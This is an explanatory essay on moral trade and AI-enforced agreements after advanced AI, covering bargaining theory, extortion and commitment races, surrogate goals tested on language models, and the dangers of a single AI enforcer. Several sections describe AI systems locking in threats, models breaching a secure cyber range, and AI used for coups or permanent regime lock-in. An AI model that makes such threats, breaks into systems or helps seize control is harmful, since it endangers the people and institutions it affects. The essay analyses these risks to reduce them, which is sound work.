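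The human side should prefer the split to a fight in which the winner takes everything and the loser scores zero, unless its chance of winning is above 90 percent. For the utilitarian side, the threshold is 99.99 percent. Tomasik argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may both expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all struggle.

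It is less clear that bargaining would lead to splits like these. If the utilitarians start with 1 percent of every galaxy, they can offer only their 1 percent of the Milky Way in exchange for the other 99 percent of the distant galaxies. The majority will accept only if it sees almost no value in the distant galaxies. Otherwise it will want to keep many of them. The split also has to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which both sides do well, and much harder to stop one side from trampling the other later. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, which would make most of the population its enforcers.

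### Why they don't expect agreement

Nobody would need moral trade if everyone agreed about what is good and wanted to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen, even with superintelligent advisers. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, someone who wants pure pleasure and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied may want very different worlds, even if they want similar things today.

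If moral realism is true, the correct moral view may seem alien to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may choose not to learn moral truths that would require large sacrifices from them. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and behave as before.

If moral realism is false, there is no correct answer for everyone to discover. Two people could both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, and what kind of mind should have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people who start with different intuitions and reflect on them differently would answer all such questions the same way.

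Wealth might not make people much more generous either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, even though one might expect people who already have everything they want for themselves to spend the rest on others.

This argument relies on a claim from an earlier essay in the same series that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If many different futures were about equally good, rough agreement would be enough. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, but he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent. Much of his optimism comes from the chance that some people will find the right view and trade with everyone else, though he leaves aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

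### What makes two views tradeable

People with different moral views can gain from trade when they want different resources. One group might want star systems with habitable planets, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful parts of space. Location can matter too, since some may care especially about our own solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention time and risk.

Suppose an impatient group values a unit of resources in a hundred years at a tenth of a unit today, while a patient group values them equally. Each group has 10 units now and will get another 10 in a hundred years. The impatient group values its total at 11, and the patient group values its total at 20. If the impatient group trades its 10 later units for 4 of the patient group's current units, those values rise to 14 and 26. The patient group has to hand over its 4 units immediately and wait a century for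 the 10 in return, so the deal is worth little without an enforcer.

Groups could also trade because they differ in how much risk they will accept. Even a superintelligence might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could exchange its claim there for a smaller but safer one. But some ordinary reasons to trade may become weaker. For example, if all investors had superintelligent advice, they would probably disagree less about what will happen.

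Two groups can also gain by spending their resources on something that satisfies both their views at once, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and each controls 100 units of resources. They could build two separate societies, or a single society whose members are both blissful and wise. This table compares them with two religious groups that want as much worship as possible, but of different gods. A unit spent on what a group likes best scores 1 for that group and 0 for the other.

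| The two groups | Best hybrid, per unit | Each uses its own 100 units | All 200 units go to the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss and wisdom | 0.9 for each group | 100 each | 180 each |
| Rival gods | 0.3 for each group | 100 each | 60 each |

The first pair should merge their societies, but the second pair, the religious groups, should not. The religious groups agree about more, since both think worship is what matters, but they have less to gain from trading with each other. Each would probably do better trading with an environmentalist.

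Pooling resources this way is worthwhile only if each group considers the hybrid more than half as good as what it would have built alone. Even a perfect hybrid at most doubles each side's score. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require one good that is nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, which is hard to imagine.

### When every galaxy counts the same

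Every group in the table values resources linearly, so twice as much is twice as good. The splits at the start of this section work because one side doesn't value resources this way. Most people would be nearly satisfied with 0.01 percent of the universe, so they would lose little by giving up the rest.

Suppose we replace them with a ruler who wants as many shrines to himself as possible. 0.01 percent of the universe gives him 0.01 percent of what he wants. He loses as much with each galaxy he gives the utilitarians as he did with the last, and all they can offer in return is another galaxy. If both sides value the same galaxies in the same proportions, and no hybrid of shrines and happiness is good enough, they have nothing to trade. They might still sign a treaty to avoid a destructive war, but even a perfect enforcer couldn't make the peace worth more to them than the galaxies they already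 had.

Linear values seem rare today. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to become more common, because rich people satisfy their other wants first and spend the rest on whatever they never tire of. These values need not be altruistic. Some people might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that people with the right altruistic values will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If they are 1 in 1,000 of everyone, they would be about 1 in 100 of people with linear values. If people with linear values then end up controlling nearly everything in equal shares, and can't gain by trading, the future would achieve only about 1 percent of what people with the right values hoped for.

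One kind of deal could still greatly benefit people with linear values. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which they value at 1,000. A galaxy filled instead with flourishing civilisations is worth 1 to every one of the million people. Each person therefore gets 1,000 if everyone chooses simulations, but 1,000,000 if everyone chooses civilisations.

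But a person who keeps making simulations while everyone else switches scores 1,000,999. An enforcer can hold people to a contract they have signed, but it can't make them sign. If the contract takes effect only when all million have signed, any one person can block it by refusing. If it can take effect without some of them, each person would prefer to be left out. Forethought adds that people might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared project and had no reason to contribute to it.

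Forethought first hoped that superintelligence would make voluntary contracts work here, but came to think the problem was surprisingly hard to escape. It now leans towards spreading power widely and letting governments tax people for projects that voters support. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse among others, also argues that adapted markets and democratic institutions can supply public goods and redistribute wealth peacefully, without radical new institutions.

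Taxation also carries a risk for minorities, because a majority that can tax everyone for its favourite projects may also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which on some views outlaw some of the best experiences people can buy. The plan also assumes people share some goals. If people always spent a fixed fraction of their budget on each kind of good, they would spend no more on the shared project, no matter how cheap cooperation made it.

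### Could moral trade matter as much as ordinary trade?

Ordinary trade lets people specialise, and without it there would be no cities or advanced technology. Ord thinks the gains from moral trade could be large, but he doubts that they could match those from ordinary trade, because one type of trade may be enough to get most of the benefit and because counterfactual trust is difficult.

AI might weaken the second reason, though more for deals between AI delegates than for deals with people like Paul, because an enforcer can test the delegates.

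AI would not remove the first reason, but that reason seems much weaker for distant galaxies than for today's economy. Someone deciding what to do with a galaxy they will never visit has little to gain from it personally, so most of what they care about there will be moral or ideological. By the time people make such decisions, ordinary trade may already have produced most of its benefits. Ord's present-day examples are charities with opposite aims, whose budgets total billions of dollars a year, and the many people who buy meat from badly treated animals even though they would lose little by giving it up.

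We may never be able to say which kind of trade brings greater gains. Ord points out that moral views have no common scale. If moral trade made the world 10 percent better according to every view, we could call that a 10 percent gain. But if a utilitarian thinks the world is a million times better and an environmentalist thinks it is 5 percent better, we have no clear way to average the two.

### A good deal that nobody makes

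So far the parties have been able to see which deals were worth making. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be especially helpful in enforcing agreements, but they are less sure how much it would help parties reach them. AI advisers could correct mistakes in reasoning, such as two countries each overestimating their own strength. But even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree. If a deal would produce a gain of 100 and each side has bound itself to refuse anything less than 60, no division is acceptable to both. Better ways to make commitments could help the two sides settle on a fair division, but they could also make it impossible for either side to back down.

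Private information can prevent a deal even if nobody makes such a commitment. Suppose Victoria wants to pay a stranger to give up meat for a year. She would pay up to $600, and he would do it for anything over $400, so at $500 each would be $100 better off. But neither knows the other's figure, and each thinks it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000.

They agree to write down a price each. If hers is at least as high as his, they will trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they will walk away. If Victoria writes $600, she may pay more than she needed to, so she writes something lower and accepts some risk of losing the deal. The stranger asks for more than $400 for the same reason. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far each should go. With these numbers, a seller whose true figure is *s* should ask for

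⅔*s* + $250,

and a buyer whose true figure is *b* should offer

⅔*b* + $83.

So the stranger asks for $517, Victoria offers $483, and they make no deal. He goes on eating meat, even though an enforcer could have guaranteed that both of them kept any deal they made.

A cleverer procedure wouldn't solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining can meet all of these conditions:

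- The two trade whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither can expect to gain by lying about their figure if the other is honest.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller who care only about their average gain. Each knows only their own figure, and the two figures are independent. The two ranges of possible figures must overlap and have no gaps.

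In Victoria's case, the conditions conflict because keeping both sides honest takes more money than the trade produces. If buyers and sellers like these always traded when they should, they would gain an average of $167 per meeting, counting the meetings that end without a deal. But Victoria has to keep some of the gain, or she would do better by pretending to care less about animals. It takes an average of $167 to keep the buyer honest and another $167 to keep the seller honest, so somebody else would have to supply the missing $167.

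Without that money, the best they can do is trade only when Victoria's figure is at least $250 higher than the stranger's, which the midpoint rule already achieves. About 44 percent of the worthwhile deals then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 percent of the possible gain is lost.

Other cases can be worse, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that in some cases no procedure can do better than half. Designing the best procedure requires knowing exactly how likely each figure is. Earlier work showed that a much simpler procedure, in which a randomly chosen side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, captures at least 32 percent. So private information would probably not ruin moral trade between two honest parties, though it could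 greatly reduce their gains.

Some arrangements avoid the problem. Trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a large market in promises to give up meat would waste less of the possible gains than Victoria and one stranger do. Two great powers can't form a large market, but *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result by the economist Preston McAfee that could suit them better. If the expected gains are large enough, trade can be fully efficient with the help of a third party that knows neither side's figure and makes up the difference between what one pays and what the other receives. An AI enforcer that already held both sides' bonds might be able to do this.

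An AI that could read each side's true figure would remove the problem, because the theorem assumes that the figures are private. Secure hardware could keep Victoria's figure from leaking, but it couldn't verify that she had entered the true one. She might also refuse to let an AI read it, since keeping it secret lets her hold out for a better price.

### What people bring to the table

An enforcer holds people to the deal they make, but the terms depend on how each side would do without a deal. Suppose two groups want the same 100 galaxies for different purposes. If they fought, the stronger group would end up with 80 and the weaker with 10, and the war would ruin the other 10. The stronger group therefore won't accept fewer than 80. If they evenly split the 10 they save by not fighting, they get 85 and 15, and a perfect enforcer will preserve that split. The weaker group is better off than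 after a war, but if its moral view is the right one, most of the galaxies will still be used for something other than what that view favors.

Trade also can't help a view that nobody with power holds. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if only a few people control the future, it is less likely that any of them will have the right values. The million galaxy owners would lose their best deal if one of them owned everything, because that person would fill every galaxy with simulations of themselves.

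Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that people make some deals early, while they don't know who will end up powerful. The terms then tend to reflect mutual benefit more than relative power. But people may sign away a lot before they understand what they are doing, so Forethought also suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

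Signing early doesn't help those who can never bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much moral progress came from mistreated groups that protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do either, and people kill around 200 million of them a day. Designers might also create digital minds that never complain, whatever their lives are like.

Moral trade can protect such beings only as far as somebody else is willing to pay. Suppose it costs $1 to give a hen a better cage, and people like Victoria have $1 million to spend. They can buy better cages for a million hens, and an enforcer can make sure that the farmers install them. If there are a billion hens, the other 999 million stay in their old cages, however badly they suffer. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar objection to letting bargaining decide how much each being's interests count. They think this approach comes "perilously close"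 to saying that might makes right, and gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak.

People could instead guarantee everyone a minimum share before any bargaining starts. Bostrom and Shulman think a plausible case can be made for giving each person at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe. For 8 billion people, this is 0.0008 percent of the total, so even someone with linear values would give up very little. Bostrom and Shulman say nonhuman animals should be helped too, but they don't suggest a share for them.

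## Enforced threats and agreements that harm others

People with a guaranteed share of the universe could still lose it to an extortionist, and better enforcement might make that more likely. A device that can enforce promises can also enforce threats, because both commit a person to doing something they would later rather not do.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat lots of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on something he considers worthless. Suppose the resources are worth 10 to each of them, and that carrying out the threat would be as bad as losing 1 for Alice and losing 30 for Bob.

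| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't exist | – | 0 |
| Bob pays | 10 | −10 |
| Bob refuses and Alice drops the threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries it out | −1 | −30 |

If Alice can't bind herself, Bob should refuse. She would then lose 1 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, so she would drop it. But suppose she first installs a self-commitment device that will mistreat the animals unless Bob pays. Bob now loses 30 if he refuses and 10 if he pays, so he pays.

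Bob would have been better off if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or refuses. In an ordinary moral trade, he could turn down the offer and be no worse off than before he heard it, but Alice's device takes that option away. Paying leaves Bob 20 better off than refusing, so an enforcer that checked only whether both sides preferred the deal to no deal could miss that the threat harms him. The enforcer has to compare Bob's outcome with what it would have been if Alice had made no threat.

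The differences in moral views that make moral trade possible also mean that someone who makes one of these threats loses little by carrying it out. Someone who shared Bob's concern for animals would hate to carry out this one, but Alice would lose only the resources it takes.

### How a few threats could cancel the gains

If Bob always paid, no animals would suffer. But he may have committed never to pay, or Alice may misjudge whether he will. With these numbers, her threats are profitable if more than 1 victim in 11 pays. If she threatens a hundred people like Bob and ten pay, she gains 10 overall after carrying out the other ninety threats, and her victims lose 2,800 in total.

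MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a small risk of threats being carried out could wipe out much of what people hope to gain from bargaining. Suppose trade would raise the value of the future from 40 to 90 percent of the best possible, but people spend some of their resources carrying out threats. The table shows how large that share would have to be to do serious damage.

| Harm from a unit spent on threats, compared with the most good a unit can do | Share that cancels the gains from trade | Share that makes the future worse than nothing |
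|---|---|---|
| Equal | 26% | 47% |
| 10 times as large | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| 100 times as large | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The lower rows apply to moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness. They would also apply if producing suffering turned out to take far fewer resources than producing anything good enough to make up for it.

Some views put a limit on how good a future can be. On these views, how much executed threats lower a future's value depends on how the limit is applied. Suppose the good things in a future add up to 1,000,000, the executed threats add up to −10,000, and the limit is 100. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit still gives this future the full 100. A view that limits only the good things gives it 100 − 10,000, or −9,900. If the bad things have a separate limit of −100, the total is zero.

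Threats could do damage even if nobody carried them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the right moral view would be less willing to threaten others, and so would lose resources to people with fewer scruples. They think preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but admit that they haven't studied the problem closely. Little has been published on it, partly because writing about threats might encourage them, so nobody has a good estimate of how common they would be.

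### The race to commit first

Bob could have protected himself by installing his own device first, one that never pays. If Alice saw it in time, she would have no reason to threaten him. Each of them therefore wants to commit before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this situation.

The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. If both do it at the same time, they crash.

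The race also pushes people to commit before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what is fair. Suppose one thinks it deserves 55 percent of whatever they divide, and the other thinks an even split is fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they fight an all-out war over the disputed 5 percent.

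The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, points out that a short delay in verifying a rival's commitment could let two AIs commit to incompatible demands. Each could lock in a demand for 60 percent before finding out what the other had done.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem. People rarely end up in fights like these, but they also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code.

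An enforcer could slow the race by publishing commitments a month before they became binding. Two parties that had both demanded 60 percent would then have time to back down. Each might still hold out until the last day, hoping the other would give way.

### Refusing to pay

Suppose that without a policy of never paying, Bob would face one threat and pay 10. With the policy, he loses nothing if it deters Alice and 30 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if it deters more than two-thirds of threats. How many it deters depends on whether people like Alice can see and believe the policy, and whether they have already committed themselves.

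Some AI researchers prefer a softer policy of refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one insists on $6 or no deal. If the other accepts slightly less often than five times in six, the demand earns less than $5 on average, so asking for half would have been better. The policy works well when people honestly disagree about what is fair, because most deals still go through. Against Alice, it is almost the same as never paying, because Bob would have to refuse more than ten times in eleven.

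Bostrom and Shulman hope that AI could discourage "hardball" tactics that leave everyone worse off, by giving people a way to make credible commitments. They don't explain how, but one possibility is that enough people bind themselves to refuse to pay. If more than 10 in 11 of Alice's possible victims did so, and she couldn't tell which ones would pay, her threats would lose money. But if each threat cost her only 0.1, more than 99 percent would have to refuse.

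### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI delegate so that threats will target something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the extra goal to a "honeypot".

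Bob could make his delegate care as much about Alice burning her own money as about her mistreating animals. Alice could then threaten to burn 1 unit of money instead, as much as the original threat would cost her to carry out. The delegate would give in as often as before, so she would do just as well. But if it refused, she would burn the money and Bob would lose nothing. If all hundred of her victims did this and she went along with it, their total losses would fall from 2,800 to 100, which is what the ten who give in would still pay.

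If the delegate treats both threats exactly alike, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes a delegate that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal. This balance may be hard to get right because, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each target is.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. It used 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. Simply telling the models to adopt the new goal worked poorly. A better method used three separate prompts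 to have the model identify a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version. The model therefore couldn't see that the original threat was harmless when it responded.

With this method, models gave in to surrogate threats about as often as to ordinary ones. Training a model directly worked about equally well, but it changed the model's behavior more when money was at risk of burning and nobody had made a threat. These models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very out of date, and they could only give in or refuse. No one in the experiment chose which threat to make, so it doesn't show that Alice would make a surrogate threat instead of an ordinary one.

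### Keeping the bargaining but not the war

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send troops to claim the desert, a devastating war will follow.

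The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to send only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same choice with the same stakes, so they should decide as before. But decisions that would have led to war would now lead only to two leaders making rival claims in a desert. Each parliament's instructions would apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones, since otherwise a country could send troops against an unarmed rival.

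The parliaments have to trust that the commissions will take a harmless clash as seriously as a war, but they don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or even predict what the commissions will do. People might struggle to take a harmless clash that seriously, and an AI with the right surrogate goal might do it better.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its version of chicken, the second player has an extra option that gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never choose this option without being paid. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding contract then determines what they actually do and who pays whom.

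| What the players choose | Ordinary game | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff under the contract is half the old payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and no outcome is worse for either of them.

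Without the extra option, the players can sell an outsider the right to be paid whenever they would have crashed. Both agree to swerve in reality, but if both write "dare", each pays the outsider 12. Each then has −9, the same as in a crash, but the outsider gains what they lose. If the outsider expects each player to write "dare" one time in six, this right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players can split the price. The outsider must have no way to influence the players, because it profits when both write "dare".

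These methods assume that players can transfer value to each other unit for unit, which moral traders often can't do. When several improvements are possible, the players also have to bargain over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make that bargaining harder.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could fight a simulated war and honour the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a general version, in which programs bargain as usual but switch to a better outcome if they would otherwise clash. The loser of a simulated war would still be tempted to ignore the result, so an enforcer would be useful here. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may suit inspectors better than examining a delegate's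 goals.

Because all these schemes make failure less harmful, a rival may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join only if joining doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. It also warns that hasty early commitments could rule these schemes out. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war has killed everyone who could approve the change.

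### Could an enforcer refuse to enforce threats?

An enforcer could decline to carry out threats, but Alice could then build her own device. To stop her, the enforcer would have to punish people for making threats, so it would need to distinguish threats from hard bargaining.

As with Kaufman's homeowner and the sea view, one test is whether Alice would mistreat the animals if Bob had nothing to give her. She wouldn't, so this is a threat. But the enforcer would have to know what each party would have done otherwise, which was hard to establish for carbon credits. Alice could also pass the test by opening a cruel farm that made a small profit.

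The test also allows some harmful demands, because someone who insists on 60 percent and will otherwise walk away is only threatening to return to the default.

It would also forbid some useful threats. A country that promises to retaliate if attacked has no wish to do so otherwise, and a bond is a threat to take someone's money. The enforcer could make an exception for penalties that both sides accepted in advance. This would allow bonds and treaty penalties and still rule out Alice's threat, because Bob never agreed to it. But it would stop a country from deterring an enemy with which it had no treaty, and few governments would accept that.

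People who profit from threats would also have reason to object to a ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal system able to prevent such threats reliably would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Suppose nine in ten of Alice's victims would pay. On average, each threat then earns her 8.9 and costs the victim 12. If the victims instead paid her 10 for each threat she gave up under a ban, both sides would gain. But these payments would still be extortion, and everyone else would learn that the ability to make threats is worth money.

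People who expected to make threats as often as they received them should accept a ban without compensation, because threats destroy value overall. But some moral views are much more exposed to threats than others. Anyone anywhere can threaten a person who cares about all suffering, while a person who cares only about one well-defended planet has less to fear. A ban would probably be easiest to agree on early, before people knew who would be in a position to make threats.

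### Deals that are bad for everyone else

Even a deal free of threats can hurt people who had no part in it. Ord points out that moral trade is guaranteed to make things better only by the standards of those who trade. Rebecca and Christopher both like Oxfam, but someone who thinks foreign aid does harm would prefer that they had kept making opposing donations that cancelled out.

Ord thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade enough, especially since many trades also please outsiders. He adds that a trade could be bad according to the correct moral view even if nobody holds that view, but he doubts this would be common, because people's views probably cluster near the truth.

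His reply is most convincing for a large, open market. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to each of two groups and harms a third group by 20. If the third group has resources, it can give the others 6 each to drop the deal, and all three will be better off than if it went ahead. If the third group has nothing to offer, it loses 20. When two governments divide space between them, the people who hold most moral views may have nothing to offer.

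Some agreements benefit the parties only because they harm outsiders. Two companies that agree to keep prices high face the same dilemma as Rebecca and Christopher, since each could gain by undercutting the other. Customers benefit from that temptation, and an enforcer could remove it by holding a bond from each company. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination could help criminal conspiracies, from price-fixing to terrorism. Groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would be especially hard to deter, because threats of punishment would have little effect on them. The law might have to target such a group's goals or whoever created its members.

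Bostrom and Shulman expect coordination at one level to weaken coordination at another. A strong cartel can resist the government that is supposed to regulate it, while a better-coordinated government can break up cartels more easily. An enforcer could refuse to uphold illegal agreements, as courts do, which would help against price-fixing in a well-run country.

Enforcing only lawful agreements would not help against a despot who writes the laws. His contract with his own security forces would be legal in his country, so an enforcer that upheld every lawful agreement would uphold it. Despots have to keep powerful supporters and much of the public reasonably content, because any of them might turn on the regime. Bostrom and Shulman worry that better coordination would reduce this need and make despots harder to overthrow. They add that peace between countries might become harder to keep if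 governments could reliably stop their people from revolting against a war.

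## The dangers of a single enforcer and ways to limit them

An enforcer strong enough to hold two great powers to a deal can also rob them both. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) studies the same dilemma in ordinary government. People need a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts, but a state that strong can confiscate what they own. He finds that federalism, which divides power between national and regional governments, was critical to protecting markets in England and the United States.

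Appointing a second enforcer to watch the first doesn't settle the matter, because somebody then has to watch the second. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, describes several ways to stop this chain of guardians from going on forever:

- Some rules need no guardian. Spikes at a car park exit slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way.
- Some people in power sincerely want the rules to work and can discipline officials who break them. Hurwicz calls these people "intervenors".
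- Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption.
- Three guards can watch one another in a circle.

Forethought hopes for a jointly designed, tamper-proof AI. Such an AI would in effect be as hard to bribe as the spikes and as well-meaning as an intervenor.

Even if the two countries can build such an AI, they will have protected only its motives. The enforcer also needs evidence, computers, electricity and weapons, and an attacker can go after any of these. If somebody forges satellite images of a secret Chinese missile factory, even an honest enforcer will punish China by mistake. An attacker who can't change the enforcer's aims may still be able to switch it off and give its robots to another system.

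Nobody could repair a fully tamper-proof enforcer, even if its designers had made a mistake. But if the designers left a way to correct mistakes, somebody might use it to seize control.

### Seizure by insiders

Most coups need the army to join in or at least stand aside. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime could rule this out by replacing its human supporters with AI systems that share its goals. This sounds reassuring for an enforcer, since no general could persuade its AI systems to join a coup.

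But the same change removes an old protection, which is that a plotter needs many people to cooperate. If a plotter needs 20 officers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of going along, the chance of getting all of them is about 1 percent. If the plotter needs only the 3 engineers who can retrain the army's AI, the chance is 51 percent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to closely imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it, so that nobody in the regime would have refused an order.

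Keeping the enforcer small only partly reduces the danger. The earlier example had two countries of strength 100 each and a joint force of strength 50, which could not conquer both. But a faction that seized the joint force along with one country's army would have a strength of 150 against the other country's 100.

The two countries could agree that any change to the enforcer needs approval from both. If each country's officials have a 5 percent chance of approving a corrupt change, and they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.25 percent. But either side can also block a repair. If each has a 20 percent chance of refusing a genuine fix, 36 percent of fixes will be blocked. The real figure could be higher, because a flaw often favours one side, and that side will want to keep it.

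### Breaking in

Outsiders may not need anyone's approval to compromise an enforcer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the UK AI Security Institute's most secure simulated network in every completed run, without human help, even though the network had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience.

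The test was easier than attacking a real enforcer would be. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A treaty enforcer would presumably have capable AI defending it around the clock. The speed of progress is more worrying, because no model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April. Two countries that approved an enforcer's security in the spring might have had to replace that security by winter, and they would want the enforcer to last for decades.

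Attackers can also get in through people. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). A proof that the exchange's wallet software was correct might not have stopped any of this. The FBI has blamed North Korean hackers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). An escrow agent that held bonds for rival governments would have to expect attackers at least as determined.

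Binance quickly replenished most of the affected assets, reaching 98 percent by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). An escrow agent with enough reserves could likewise replace stolen bonds, but nobody could replace a stolen army, because the thief could use it to stop anyone who tried.

Hurwicz's lecture also helps explain why the encouraging results on contracts between programs don't settle this question. Game theorists usually assume that players choose only among the moves the rules allow. Hurwicz calls this the legal game and distinguishes it from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. Rebecca and Christopher's programs read each other and both pay Oxfam in the legal game, but in the true game Christopher might hack the computer that runs them.

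### One mistake, made everywhere

Copies of an AI enforcer that all run the same model will often make the same mistake, whereas human officials make different ones. Suppose the enforcer rules on 1,000 deals a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong on average. If its errors are independent, it misjudges about 10 deals a year, and people can appeal or pay compensation. If the errors all come from one rare fault, it might rule correctly on every deal for 99 years and get all 1,000 wrong in the next. The average is still 10 a year, but the bad year could make every treaty collapse at once.

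*AGI and Lock-in* recommends spare copies to protect against accidents, but notes their limits. A meteor that hits a computer would destroy every copy of the data stored on it. Copies in other cities would survive, but they would share any flaw in the design.

Using many different enforcers has a drawback too. Forethought suspects that a central interpreter would work better for complicated goals, since AI systems that each kept their own version of the goals might diverge and end up in conflict. It admits that a central interpreter would be a single point of failure, and suggests having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

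### How enforcement could become permanent

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely. AI loyal to the constitution would control the army and police, and copies of the AI would be kept in many places, as in his plan for a treaty between two countries. The government would periodically restart the original AI to check that the working systems still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

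No past regime has lasted nearly that long. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses the main reasons and argues that AI could weaken each of them.

| What has brought regimes down or changed them | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or something similar, would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
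| New technology | The printing press helped spread Protestantism | A regime that was already dominant could absorb new inventions |
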